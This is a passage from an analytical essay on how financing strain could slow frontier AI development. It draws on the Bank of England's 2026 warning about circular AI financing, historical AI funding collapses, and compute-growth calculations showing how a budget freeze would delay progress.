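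The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that uses the money to buy its chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank warned that such connections make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

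Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank put the total exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion. This figure adds leases, guarantees and promised purchases to existing debt, so it covers more than Bloomberg's count. It is not a loss or a debt that falls due all at once.

Higher interest rates could limit funding even if customers were happy with the product. The Information cites an estimate by Jensen Huang of Nvidia that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. A company that borrowed the whole amount would pay $2.5 billion a year in interest at 5 percent and $3.5 billion at 7 percent, so a project that was just profitable at the lower rate might not be worth building at the higher one. The Bank of England found government bond yields near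 two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and thought that AI investment itself might be pushing interest rates up.

After a panel on these problems with executives from three smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, The Information described capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite. Based on Anthropic's plans, it finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. Both could be right, because lenders give better terms to companies with steady profits, high credit ratings and long contracts. A credit squeeze would probably hurt small cloud companies first, leaving the leading developers with fewer suppliers and slowing the growth of frontier training before stopping it.

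### What ended earlier booms

AI funding has collapsed before, but these collapses support the sufficiency argument only if funders left because cheap systems were good enough. If they left because the systems disappointed them, the collapses instead show what can happen when AI falls short of what was promised.

The first round of cuts began with machine translation. In *Language and Machines* (1966), a committee advising the American government reported that computers translated more slowly and less accurately than people, and at about twice the cost. It also found no shortage of human translators. Government funding for machine translation then largely ended. In this case, the cheaper alternative that was good enough for customers was human translators rather than a narrower AI system.

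In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the main public funder of science in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973). He thought researchers had delivered far less than they had promised. Methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew explosively. Britain then ended most of its support for AI at all but a few universities. Lighthill was more favourable towards automation for particular jobs, and he thought successful programs owed much to human knowledge of their subject. He favoured moving money to narrower work, as the sufficiency argument would predict, but his reason was that general methods had failed, not that narrow systems had met everyone's needs.

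American military funders also became less patient in the 1970s. Congress had told them to support research with a clear military use. Their research agency ended a five-year speech recognition programme in 1976 and did not fund the follow-up that researchers wanted. The best system could recognise about 1,000 words, but only in sentences with a restricted grammar, so it was not good enough for ordinary speech.

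The collapse of the late 1980s is a closer match. Expert systems did useful, narrow work. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used one called XCON to choose the parts for each customer's order, and estimates put the savings at tens of millions of dollars a year. That success did not lead customers to pay for steadily more general AI, but the collapse came more from disappointment with expert systems than from satisfaction with them. They were expensive to keep up to date, since staff had to revise thousands of rules as products changed, and they failed on cases the rules did not cover. Many companies found that their own systems were not worth the trouble.

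Cheap, adequate products did destroy one part of that industry. Many AI programmers worked on specialised computers built for the programming language Lisp, which could cost as much as a house. By 1987, ordinary workstations could run the same programs for much less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Workstations were a cheaper, more general product, which is also the kind of rival that most threatens frontier models. Yet workstations kept improving because customers outside AI paid for better ones, and AI researchers later benefited.

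### Ten times the effective compute on a fixed budget

Suppose investors stop increasing training budgets but do not cut them. Better chips and training methods would still raise effective compute, and the time it takes to rise tenfold is:

years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(*s* × *h* × *a*)

Here *s*, *h* and *a* are the yearly growth factors for spending, computing power per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. When spending is constant, *s* is 1.

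Epoch AI found that computing power per dollar of chips sold rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 (likely range 36 to 66 percent), so *h* is 1.49. It rose by only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

The figure for algorithms is much less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. An essay in an Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) puts it at only about 1.6 if the training data and model size stay the same.

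The table compares constant spending with spending that triples every year, which is about OpenAI's recent rate according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Months to a tenfold rise, constant spending | Months to a tenfold rise, spending triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 18 |
| 1.6-fold | 32 | 14 |
| Threefold | 18 | 11 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 7 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a budget freeze would lengthen the wait from 11 months to 18. In five years under the freeze, the developer would make the progress that growing budgets would have delivered in just under three. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the freeze would matter even less. A memory shortage like the one in Matsuoka's more expensive scenario, where the price of computing falls by only 10 percent a year, would lengthen the 18-month wait to 23 months.

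MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates an even faster decline, with the computation needed to match an existing ability falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This estimate is less useful here because followers can save computation through distillation, which the leader can't do without a stronger model to copy.

### Algorithms that need bigger computers

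In the table, algorithms keep improving at the same rate however much developers spend. That is probably too optimistic, because the experiments behind those improvements cost money. Developers also spend billions of dollars on better training data, which may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

Some methods also save more computation in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to an early kind of transformer cut the computation needed by a factor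 of 352 at the scale of 2023's large training runs.

By one estimate, training became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as budgets grew. If budgets had stayed small, efficiency would have improved far less. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolated from much smaller ones.

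Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals computation multiplied by either algorithm quality or computation, whichever is smaller. If computation is 100 units, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing unless computation also grows. If spending stayed constant, better chips would still increase computation by 49 percent a year. The limit on capability is the square of computation, so it would rise by a factor of 2.2 a year and take almost three years to rise tenfold.

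Researchers might adapt, however. They may have concentrated on methods that suit large training runs because budgets were growing. If budgets were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without larger runs.

### How long a slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the most direct forecast. They use METR's measure of task length and assume that algorithms improve only as fast as computing for experiments allows. Task length and research computing have both grown at steady rates, so in their model:

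future growth in task length = past growth in task length × (future growth in computing ÷ past growth in computing)

Halving the growth rate of computing therefore halves the growth rate of task length. They applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50 percent success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
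| One-month tasks, 80 percent success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50 percent success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50 percent success, if extra computing helps less and less | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The projected dates may already be too late, since task length has recently grown faster than the trend used to project them, but the rule can still give a rough idea of what a freeze would do. OpenAI's research computing and its models' task length grew at nearly the same rate. If that continued and better chips were the only source of growth in computing, task length would grow by about 49 percent a year, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of two.

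This is much slower than the 18 months in the middle of the earlier table, partly because the two calculations measure different things, but mainly because Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms depends on computing power. Their evidence is limited, because they checked the link between computing power and task length on only two families of open-weight models. They also found signs that the link weakened in the largest of those models. Adding human researchers to their calculation makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing power then reduces the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50.

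AI systems that do research could change the result more, if they became good enough to keep improving algorithms without more computers or people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold even though the engineers' estimate is probably too high. At that rate, AI would partly offset a freeze, but progress would still gradually slow. The gain per point seems to be rising, so it could still reach 15 percent.

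### Restarting after a complete stop

If investors stopped paying for frontier training altogether, existing models would keep working, but progress in general ability would depend on public money, small laboratories and whatever research the remaining AI companies could afford.

The next model would also become cheaper to train during a complete stop. If chips kept improving at 49 percent a year, a training run that cost $4 billion at the start would cost about $540 million five years later, even without better algorithms. A model that could not repay its cost before the stop might be a good investment by then. Chips might improve more slowly without frontier developers buying them, but sales to companies that run cheap models would still pay for much of that work. Investors would therefore have to keep refusing to fund new models even as training became cheaper each year, and a single developer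 that changed its mind could end the stop.
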